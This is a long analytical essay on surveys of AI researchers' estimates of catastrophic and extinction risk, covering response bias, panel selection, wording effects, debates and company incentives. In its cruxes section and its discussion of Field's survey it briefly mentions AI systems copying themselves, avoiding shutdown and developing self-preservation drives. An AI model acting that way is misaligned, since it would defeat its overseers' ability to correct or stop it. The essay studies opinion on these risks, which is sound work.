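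Unequal response rates between groups skew the overall mean, but they don't distort a comparison between the groups. If few industry researchers reply, the overall mean leans towards academics' views, but the industry median can still be accurate. A false gap appears when people's opinions affect whether they reply, and this effect is stronger in one group than in the other.

Suppose half of academics and half of industry researchers would give a probability of 10% or more. Academics' opinions don't affect whether they reply. In industry, 8% of the worried half reply and 12% of the rest do, perhaps because some worried employees would rather not put their views in writing. Only 40% of the industry replies would then be 10% or higher, compared with 50% of the academic ones, although the two groups hold the same views. The same process could also hide a real gap. Job titles and citation counts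 can't reveal this bias, because they don't show what nonrespondents think.

### Researchers who object to the questions

Some researchers decline to take part in surveys because they object to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully.

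Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She added that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

Dietterich's objection could mean that the questions raise respondents' estimates, or that they discourage sceptics from answering. The results don't support the idea that assuming high-level machine intelligence raises estimates. Only the value question includes that assumption, and respondents gave lower probabilities of disaster on it than on the extinction questions.

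Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. That is a fair criticism of the general wording, but respondents whose question named loss of human control gave higher estimates.

It is harder to rule out that sceptics stayed away. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which something like 10% of non-respondents seemed to have declined because of their opinions, a figure that Grace considers unlikely. Suppose it is right, that all these people would have answered 0%, and that the other non-respondents think like the people who replied. On the value question, 57.8% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Including the objectors would lower that share to:

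57.8% × (1 − 0.85 × 0.10) ≈ 53%

The median would still be 5%, but it would fall below that if people with estimates of 5% or more were over about 1.4 times as likely to reply as people with lower estimates. A difference that large is quite possible, since the industry example above implies a ratio of 1.8 between academics and industry researchers.

The best evidence against self-selection is that the median answer to the extinction question was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on the subject.

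Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she suspected junior researchers were more likely to reply, and criticised the survey team for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. Highly cited authors did reply less often, but their answers were similar to everyone else's. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The missing conferences are a more serious problem, because Grace and colleagues have no data on people they didn't invite. Researchers who study discrimination or accountability may well give different estimates.

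### How a panel's membership shapes its estimates

Organisers' choices about whom to admit to a panel can matter more than who replies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 24 AI risks that used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings anonymously, see other participants' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

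To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI research lab or safety organisation, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The remaining participants, about 40% of the panel, must have come through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Calculating a response rate for the form would require knowing how many people saw it.

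Of the 211 participants whose region appears in the results, 79% were from Europe or North America. Seventeen people were from Asia and two were from Africa. Of the 227 whose employer appears there, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models.

Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, the panel's experts gave a catastrophe within five years a mean probability above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The mean was highest, at 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 0.35% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, about a sixtieth of the panel's highest figure.

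Most of that contrast could come from the definition of a catastrophe. The tournament required the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at one million deaths, but they also counted financial losses of $100 billion or more and harms such as a global collapse of democracy, so an event could qualify without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same financial threshold in a 2026 question about a major AI-driven event, which the median expert thought more likely than not by 2050. The Delphi figures are also means, whereas the tournament's are medians, which tend to be lower for estimates of AI risk.

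The choice of experts probably also raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves may be more concerned than other experts. Participants also rated only the risks they knew about, and someone who has spent years studying a danger may find it more worrying than others do. But the published results don't show how much of the 21.5% comes from the choice of experts and how much from the threshold.

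The panel is too small to compare regions. Between 34 and 163 people were qualified to rate each risk. For dangerous capabilities the number was 120, or 44% of the panel. If the same proportion of each group rated that risk, the raters included only about seven people from Asia and about four from frontier AI companies. Judging by the confidence interval for the whole panel (16.9% to 26.4%), the mean of seven answers would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, almost as large as the estimate. For environmental harm, there may have been only two raters from Asia.

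The Delphi method could also hide regional differences in a larger panel. Participants who see that their ratings are unusual may move towards the majority, and most of this panel came from Europe and North America. Comparing regions would require the first-round ratings, which participants gave before seeing each other's answers.

### Three versions of the extinction question

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or response format of a question about the same event. The survey of AI authors is a good place to measure such effects because the team assigned the versions of each question at random. Differences between versions larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the wording. Grace and colleagues report these answers to the three versions of the extinction question:

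| Version | Replies | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 100-year deadline lowered the answers slightly, as it should have. Naming loss of control, which also narrows the question, raised them. The means are stronger evidence for this second effect than the shares answering 10% or more, because chance would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than one time in a hundred. The medians for these two versions were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when the samples were much smaller.

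A likely explanation is that a specific story is easier to imagine than a general outcome, and people tend to treat what they can easily imagine as more probable. Psychologists call one form of this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Wording effects like this can create or hide a difference between regions when researchers compare separate surveys. Suppose a team in Japan asked about loss of control and a team in Canada used the general version. They might report medians of 10% and 5% even if their respondents held identical views. If the Japanese respondents were more worried, swapping the two versions could hide the difference by making the medians equal.

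In the survey of AI authors, respondents received question versions at random, so wording could contribute to the regional gap only if the same words affected people from different regions differently. For example, "inability to control" might sound more alarming to people who grew up with certain films and news stories than to people who grew up with others. The published regional medians don't separate the three versions, so they can't show whether this happened.

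Wording has an even larger effect on timing. The forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 came from a question about every task. When Grace and colleagues asked the same thing about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. They don't know why the dates are so far apart, but they point out two differences between the questions. Respondents who got the occupations version considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, before answering, and only those who got the tasks version were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

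Other changes make no detectable difference. When the team asked how much priority society should give to AI safety research, half the respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

### Example odds and very small probabilities

The largest known framing effect on estimates of AI risk comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues describe. College graduates estimated existential risks from AI in different response formats, one of which included example odds of other unlikely events. People who saw the examples gave much lower estimates, and the results for the different formats differed by a factor of almost a million, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

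Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write "1%" because it feels like a small number. Seeing a list of rare events reminds them that they can give a much smaller one. But the list may also lower answers by suggesting that extinction belongs among freak accidents. The lower estimates aren't necessarily closer to what people believe. The experiment mainly shows that many members of the public have no settled number in mind.

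Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less prone to this effect because of their quantitative training. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, though one might expect practice at judging unlikely events to lower them. This argument is weak, since worry may be what led those respondents to think about the risk. Showing example odds to a random half of AI researchers would be a much better test.

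The examples may have less effect on people who are used to working with small probabilities. Superforecasters, unlike many members of the public, are used to choosing between 0.1% and 1%. Unless the examples lower both groups' answers by the same factor, the ratio between those answers will change, and it could change greatly. A gap between the public and trained forecasters on extinction is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers have asked the question both with and without the examples.

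### Naming the biggest worry

Open questions give a very different picture of AI researchers. The main example is a University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which asked respondents for their biggest worry about AI. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that respondents worked in more than 90 countries. Malicious use was the most common category (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, at 3.4%, was not in the top ten.

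The categories add up to about 137%, so some answers must fall into more than one category. An answer such as "losing control of AI and being wiped out" could count as both "alignment and control" and "existential risk". The 3.4% is therefore the share of answers that mentioned existential risk at all.

The 3.4% is a share of answers, so it can't be compared with a median probability of 5%, and neither figure can be used to predict the other. If 100 researchers all put the risk of extinction at 5% but think a flood of misinformation is almost certain, they might all name misinformation as their main worry. The median probability would then be 5%, and nobody would mention extinction. If instead three researchers think extinction is 90% likely and name it as their main worry, while the other 97 think it is impossible, the share naming extinction would be 3% and the median probability would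 be zero.

Prompting respondents with a list of scenarios also affects their answers. In Grace and colleagues' survey of AI authors, more than 30% of respondents expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about each of the eleven scenarios listed, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals. The two surveys had different samples, but a tenfold difference is much more likely to come from the question than from who replied. Many researchers don't think of a catastrophe first but take it seriously when they see it on a list.

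Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. This agrees with the equal medians in the survey of AI authors, but it is weak evidence that the two sectors think alike. If 500 of the answers came from industry, a share of 3.4% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true share in industry could be from about 2% to 5%.

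Open-ended questions are also poor at detecting differences in probability. If every researcher in one country doubled their estimate of existential risk from 5% to 10%, most would probably still be more worried about misuse or jobs, and the share naming existential risk might hardly change. Karanam gives no results by region, but even equal shares could hide large regional differences in how likely researchers think the risk is.

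### Predicting what other people will say

Some questions ask forecasters to predict other people's opinions, and the results are easy to misread. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about the state of AI in 2030, for example, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" progress.

It is tempting to read this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. That would be correct only if experts expected the whole panel to agree in 2030 about what had happened. Otherwise, the predicted share depends on three separate beliefs:

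Expected share choosing "rapid" = P(rapid progress) × share choosing it if progress is rapid + P(no rapid progress) × share choosing it anyway

Suppose one panellist thinks rapid progress is 40% likely but expects the panel to disagree about what counts as rapid. They expect half the members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% to choose it if it doesn't:

0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 5% = 23%

Another panellist thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely. They expect 95% of members to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to be impressed enough to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't:

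0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%

People whose probabilities differ by a factor of four can give the same answer, so the 23% can't show how much less likely the panel considers rapid progress than AI company leaders do.

This kind of question could also hide a difference between professions. If economists and computer scientists have the same idea of what the whole panel thinks, they may predict the same share even if they disagree about AI.

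### How these effects compare with group differences

The table compares the effects of wording on the 2023 survey of AI authors with the differences between groups in the same survey.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| **Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment** | |
| Researchers educated in Asia and in North America | 10% and 5% |
| Researchers in academia and in industry | 5% and 5% |
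| Loss-of-control version and general version | 10% and 5% |
| **Date by which the chance reaches 50%** | |
| Researchers educated in Asia and all others | 11 years apart |
| Respondents naming years and respondents giving probabilities | 17 years apart |
| Question about all tasks and question about all occupations | 69 years apart |

The median estimate of extinction risk differs as much between two slightly different question wordings as between researchers who studied in different regions. For timing, both wording effects are larger than the regional gap. So when two surveys used different questions, a twofold difference in their medians for extinction, or a difference of a decade or two in their dates, is not good evidence that the respondents disagree.

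Larger gaps are harder to attribute to wording. Attendees at the 2026 summit on existential security gave a median of 25%, five times the AI authors' figure, while changing the wording of the extinction question at most doubled the authors' median. The summit's selective guest list is a more plausible explanation. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question about extinction, and their medians differed by a factor of eight. Wording can't explain that gap, although the choice of experts might.

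The main remaining doubt about wording in the survey of AI authors is whether it affects people differently depending on where they studied. Testing this would take a large sample. Suppose naming loss of control raises the share answering 10% or more by 10 percentage points more in Asia than in North America. A survey would need about 780 replies to each version of the question in each region to have a good chance of detecting that difference. That is more than 3,100 replies in total, and the 2023 survey received 2,778 worldwide.

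## Do the groups differ in what they know?

The eightfold gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament may have arisen because the two groups knew different things about AI. If so, sharing information should bring their estimates closer together.

The evidence is mixed on whether the groups' estimates differ because of what they know. An hour-long event about AI risk raised the estimates of many people who knew little about the subject. But two groups of well-informed forecasters exchanged arguments for eight weeks, and their estimates remained more than a hundredfold apart.

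### Why information might matter

Each group could be reasoning well from different evidence. People who work on AI safety read papers about how advanced systems could escape human control that a specialist in medical imaging may never see. Staff at an AI company use AI for much of their work, while many other people have barely tried it. Superforecasters may know more than safety researchers or AI company staff about how often predictions of disaster have failed.

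A result by the game theorist Robert Aumann gives this explanation some theoretical support. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people who start from identical beliefs, and who all know each other's current estimates, cannot keep disagreeing. It also notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful.

Starting beliefs matter because new evidence changes a person's odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

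New odds = starting odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely we would be to see it if the event were going to happen than if it were not. Suppose Ben starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on an AI catastrophe and Carla with odds of 1 to 10. Both then see evidence with a strength of 10, which multiplies their odds by 10. Ben's odds become 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%, and Carla's become 1 to 1, or 50%. The gap between them grows from 9 percentage points to 49, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

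Sharing information reliably narrows a gap between two groups' estimates only if the gap arose because one group knew something the other didn't. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the points in dispute into definitions, facts, causes and morals. New information is most directly relevant to the disputes about facts.

### Researchers who have thought more about AI risk

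AI authors who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median estimate of the chance of extinction (9%) than those who had thought little about it (5%). This fits the idea that learning about the risk raises people's estimates, but Grace and colleagues caution that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned.

Concern alone could produce a gap of this kind. Suppose 100 worried researchers each put the risk at 15% and 100 calm ones each put it at 3%. If 60 of the worried researchers and 30 of the calm ones read about the subject, two-thirds of the readers will be worried, so their median will be 15%. Most of the non-readers will be calm, so their median will be 3%. Reading would appear to raise estimates fivefold, even though it hadn't changed anyone's estimate.

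It is also unclear whether people who had thought more were more hopeful or less hopeful about AI's benefits. Grace and colleagues' journal article contains two tables on this, and they contradict each other:

| Answers on the value question | Thought more | Thought less |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving "extremely good" more than 10% | 41% | 68% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 15% | 10% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" more than 10% | 71% | 34% |
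| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group gave a probability above 10%, the group's median can't be 5%. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the survey's overall result that only 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 10% or more. Both figures can be right only if almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount about the subject answered 10% or more.

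The table of shares therefore probably contains a mistake, and the anonymised data should show whether it does. The contradiction doesn't directly affect the medians of 9% and 5%, because they come from the separate extinction question.

### Familiarity with safety research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested knowledge more directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field asked 111 people with machine learning experience how well they knew certain technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

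Many of the respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. 'Instrumental convergence' is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, and 63% had at most heard of the term. The figure was 58% for 'scalable oversight', which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

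People who knew the terms tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23).

That correlation is weak, and a handful of safety researchers could account for nearly all of it. Field's averages for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only seven people, or about 8% of those who gave their occupation. They disagreed that the risks are overstated by about 1.5 standard deviations more than everyone else did. Suppose they also knew the term better by two standard deviations, which is an assumption. Even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents, the correlation for the whole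 sample would be about:

−0.08 × 0.92 × 1.5 × 2 ≈ −0.22

The survey may therefore mainly show that safety researchers know their own field's terms and worry about its subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded Field's study. The overall response rate was about 10%, and Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

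Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" describes. Most were unfamiliar with the specialised terms, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but a sceptic could know the arguments under other names.

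Field also ran an experiment, which can better separate cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

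### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A longer event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, had a clearer effect. Nate Soares, president of the AI safety non-profit MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

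*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Those who said they had known little beforehand moved most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
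|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The information explanation predicts this, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them. But the study had no comparison group, and the attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI causing extinction. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares both ran the event and wrote the study. They asked about prior familiarity only afterwards, when people who had just changed their minds might have been more inclined to say they had known little. Because the second survey took place at the event, nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

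Before the event, attendees who knew more about the subject did not give significantly higher or lower estimates than those who knew less, whereas among the AI authors, greater familiarity went with greater concern. The 25 attendees from academia did not differ significantly from the other 64 in their estimates or in how much their estimates changed.

The talk's effect was also small compared with the gap between this audience and AI researchers. The attendees' mean was already 34 points above the researchers' when they arrived, and the event added about six more. Their reasons for attending, or earlier influences on their views, therefore explain more of the gap than the talk does.

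A talk by a sceptic might have moved the newcomers in the other direction. If so, two groups could come to disagree just because they listen to different speakers, without either becoming better informed than the other.

### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough test is the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and a concerned group of eleven domain experts. The organisers found the concerned participants through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

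In April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The organisers asked them to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds and would preferably be known by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's final median was still about 170 times as high as the sceptics'. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

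Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of its summary objected that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's leading point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely. That omission may matter, but not having heard the case for concern is unlikely to be the main reason the sceptics were still near 0.1% after 80 hours.

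However, the project was a demanding test because the organisers recruited people who disagreed strongly. People easily persuaded by the usual arguments were less likely to be in either group. Each group also had only eleven people, so the results may not apply to superforecasters or safety researchers in general.

Experts who debate other subjects also often change their views only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Some in the last group said that both theories had evolved, or that they now knew when each side's intuition held.

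### What the two sides disagreed about

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most intellectual work this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups also had different expectations about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

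The groups based these expectations on different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. It also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a more elaborate argument, so the concerned group may have no special liking for theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong warning sign. The reply is a fair reason to be cautious about high estimates, but a good record on questions about the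 next few years is weaker evidence of good judgement about an unprecedented event.

### What would change their minds

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics unmoved by theory said a real demonstration would affect their views. Concerned participants would worry less if years of further progress produced no such finding.

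Even so, the effect would probably be small. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, one of the best cruxes had an expected effect of closing only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

Evidence that matters to both sides might not bring them together, and whether it does can depend on how one measures the distance between their estimates. Suppose, as an invented example, that a concerned forecaster at 20% would move to 26% if METR found dangerous abilities and to 11% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.12% would move to 1% or 0.02%. If METR found such abilities, the gap would grow from 20 to 25 percentage points, but the ratio between the estimates would fall from about 170 to 26. If it found none, the gap would shrink to 11 points, but the ratio would rise to more than 500.

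The groups' most informative questions were also mostly different. The concerned group's top cruxes were about progress in alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, while the sceptics' top cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Research that settled one group's doubts would often not change the other's views. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which feature heavily in public debate, were not strong cruxes for either group.

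Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Treating a respected colleague's opinion as evidence can be sensible, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to revise their views first, the group's estimate may change more slowly than the evidence alone would justify.

### Beliefs about the speed of progress

Information should do more to resolve disagreements about how fast AI is improving, because events will eventually settle them. Groups that disagree about speed can give different overall risk estimates even if they agree on how dangerous each speed would be. In the simplified two-scenario example based on the expert panel's estimates, the risk is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A group that gives rapid progress a 20% chance would then estimate the overall risk at 3.6%, and a group that gives it a 60% chance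 would estimate 6.8%. By 2030 both groups should know how fast AI has progressed, and both estimates should then be about 10% if progress was rapid or 2% if it was slow.

Groups that see different evidence could plausibly disagree this much about AI progress. For example, Anthropic's staff were much more likely than US adults to expect a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030. If the staff also thought rapid progress was more likely, and the two groups agreed on how dangerous each scenario would be, the staff would give a higher total risk.

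Different beliefs about progress can't explain the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration, though. In the two-scenario calculation, they can produce at most a fivefold gap, but the two sides' estimates differed about 170-fold. Even if the sceptics had been certain that progress would be slow, they would have had to think slow progress much less dangerous than the panel's experts do.

### Region and access to safety research

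Much of the research on AI safety is in English, so researchers in some countries may find it harder to follow. If reading it raises people's estimates of AI risk, researchers with less access to it should give lower estimates. But AI researchers educated in Asia gave a median 10% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America.

However, the AI authors are a poor test of language barriers. They publish at international English-language conferences, so nearly all of them can presumably read English papers. Language would be a bigger barrier for researchers who publish only in Chinese or Japanese, but the survey didn't invite them.

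Differences in how much people had thought about the subject probably explain little of the regional gap either. Suppose every Asia-educated author had thought about it a lot and every North America-educated author had thought about it little. If the survey's overall pattern held in both regions, their medians would be 9% and 5%, a slightly smaller gap than the actual 10% and 5%. The real difference in prior thought must be far smaller than in this example. But Grace and colleagues report the medians for region and for prior thought separately, so readers can't check whether the pattern holds in each region.

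Beliefs about progress don't seem to explain the gap either. Asia-educated authors expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, but their answers to the value question don't suggest that they think an earlier arrival is more dangerous.

Researchers in China can also encounter arguments about extreme risks from Chinese scholars, who have discussed the subject in public. But that debate may not cover the same arguments as the English-language literature, so a researcher in Beijing could know a great deal about AI safety and still not recognise the terms in Field's survey.

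A better test would be to describe particular arguments in plain words to researchers in several countries, in their own languages, and ask whether they had heard each one before. The researchers would then all answer the same extinction question. If the regional gap disappeared among those who knew the same arguments, differences in knowledge would be a likely explanation. If the gap remained, it would need another explanation, such as differences in what people in each region stand to gain from AI.

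## Do the groups differ in what they stand to gain?

A person's job can give them a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI or to play it down. Surveys of AI risk haven't measured how much such interests affect the answers, and most of what AI company employees said in public in 2026 has more than one possible explanation. Researchers who study energy costs have compared experts by employer and region. In one field they found differences of up to about a third, but the industry experts were more pessimistic than the others.

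### Incentives that point in opposite directions

People have proposed self-interested motives for almost every group that estimates AI risk. The table lists the main motives, with evidence that would support each.

| Group | Possible gain | Effect on stated risk | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Avoiding regulation | Lower | Staff give lower estimates in public than in private, especially when lawmakers are considering new rules |
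| AI company staff | Advertising powerful products, shutting out rivals | Higher | Staff give higher estimates in public than in private, and their companies back rules that cost rivals more |
| Safety organisations | Donations and influence | Higher | Estimates are higher in appeals to donors than in anonymous surveys |
| Academics | Attention and grants for their own subject | Higher for harms they study | Researchers raise their estimates for a harm after moving into the field that studies it, without new evidence |
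| National officials | Growth of the domestic AI industry | Lower | Officials give lower estimates where the industry is larger, and lower ones in public than in private |

Together, the two explanations about company staff can account for any result. A critic can attribute a low estimate to fear of regulation and a high one to marketing. Even the equal medians of academic and industry researchers in the 2023 survey of AI authors could come from some employees giving higher estimates than they believe and others giving lower ones. An explanation based on incentives is testable only if its proponents specify in advance who will distort their answers, in which direction and under what conditions.

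Regional interests poorly explain the answers to the extinction question. If people play down the danger where they expect to gain most from AI, researchers educated in Asia should give low estimates, since excitement about AI is high in most of the Asian countries polled. But their median estimate was higher than that of researchers educated in Europe or North America. Their hopeful answers to the value question fit the explanation better. However, where researchers studied may not show where they stand to gain, since someone who studied in Seoul may now own shares in a Californian company.

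### Misreporting, motivated belief and choice of job

Suppose a survey finds that staff at an AI company put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, while academics put it at 5%. Self-interest could produce this gap through misreporting, if the staff also believe 5% but write 2% to protect their employer. It could also produce the gap through motivated belief, if the staff thought 5% when they joined but over the years found reassuring arguments more convincing because alarming ones would have made their work hard to justify.

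The gap could also arise without anyone's interests affecting their answers. If people who put the risk at 10% turn down jobs at the company and people who put it at 2% accept them, the staff's average estimate will be low from the day they start.

A single survey can't distinguish these three explanations, but their implications differ. If staff are misreporting, a better survey could recover their real opinions. If their beliefs are motivated, they will give the same answer even when promised secrecy, and that answer deserves less trust. If the gap comes from their choice of job, each person's estimate may be as carefully reasoned as anyone else's, but the company's average can't show what AI researchers in general think.

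### Letters, resignations and a public estimate

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later more than 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

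The letter is evidence against the idea that company staff uniformly play down risk to avoid regulation. But the signatories asked only for the means to slow down, so signing committed their employers to very little.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of AI training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Nolan (2026) reports this in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* and adds that several other researchers have publicly resigned from AI companies with similar warnings over the past few years.

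Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how many people treated Hubinger's post as a blunder or "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing plan. A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has given a 10–20% chance of extinction. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which could discourage potential investors.

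However, Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low. The message that current products are safe and future ones will be enormously powerful would suit a company that wanted to advertise, but an honest researcher who thought the danger lay in future systems would write the same thing.

Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, quotes Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as calling Coxon's resignation "orchestrated". Showing that would take evidence of coordination, such as messages or payments. People usually give up more by resigning than by posting an opinion, which makes a resignation more convincing. How convincing it is depends on how much the person gives up, and Coxon may have lost much less if he kept his shares.

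### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei has repeatedly asked for laws that would bind his own company. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. By early December he had also proposed independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage.

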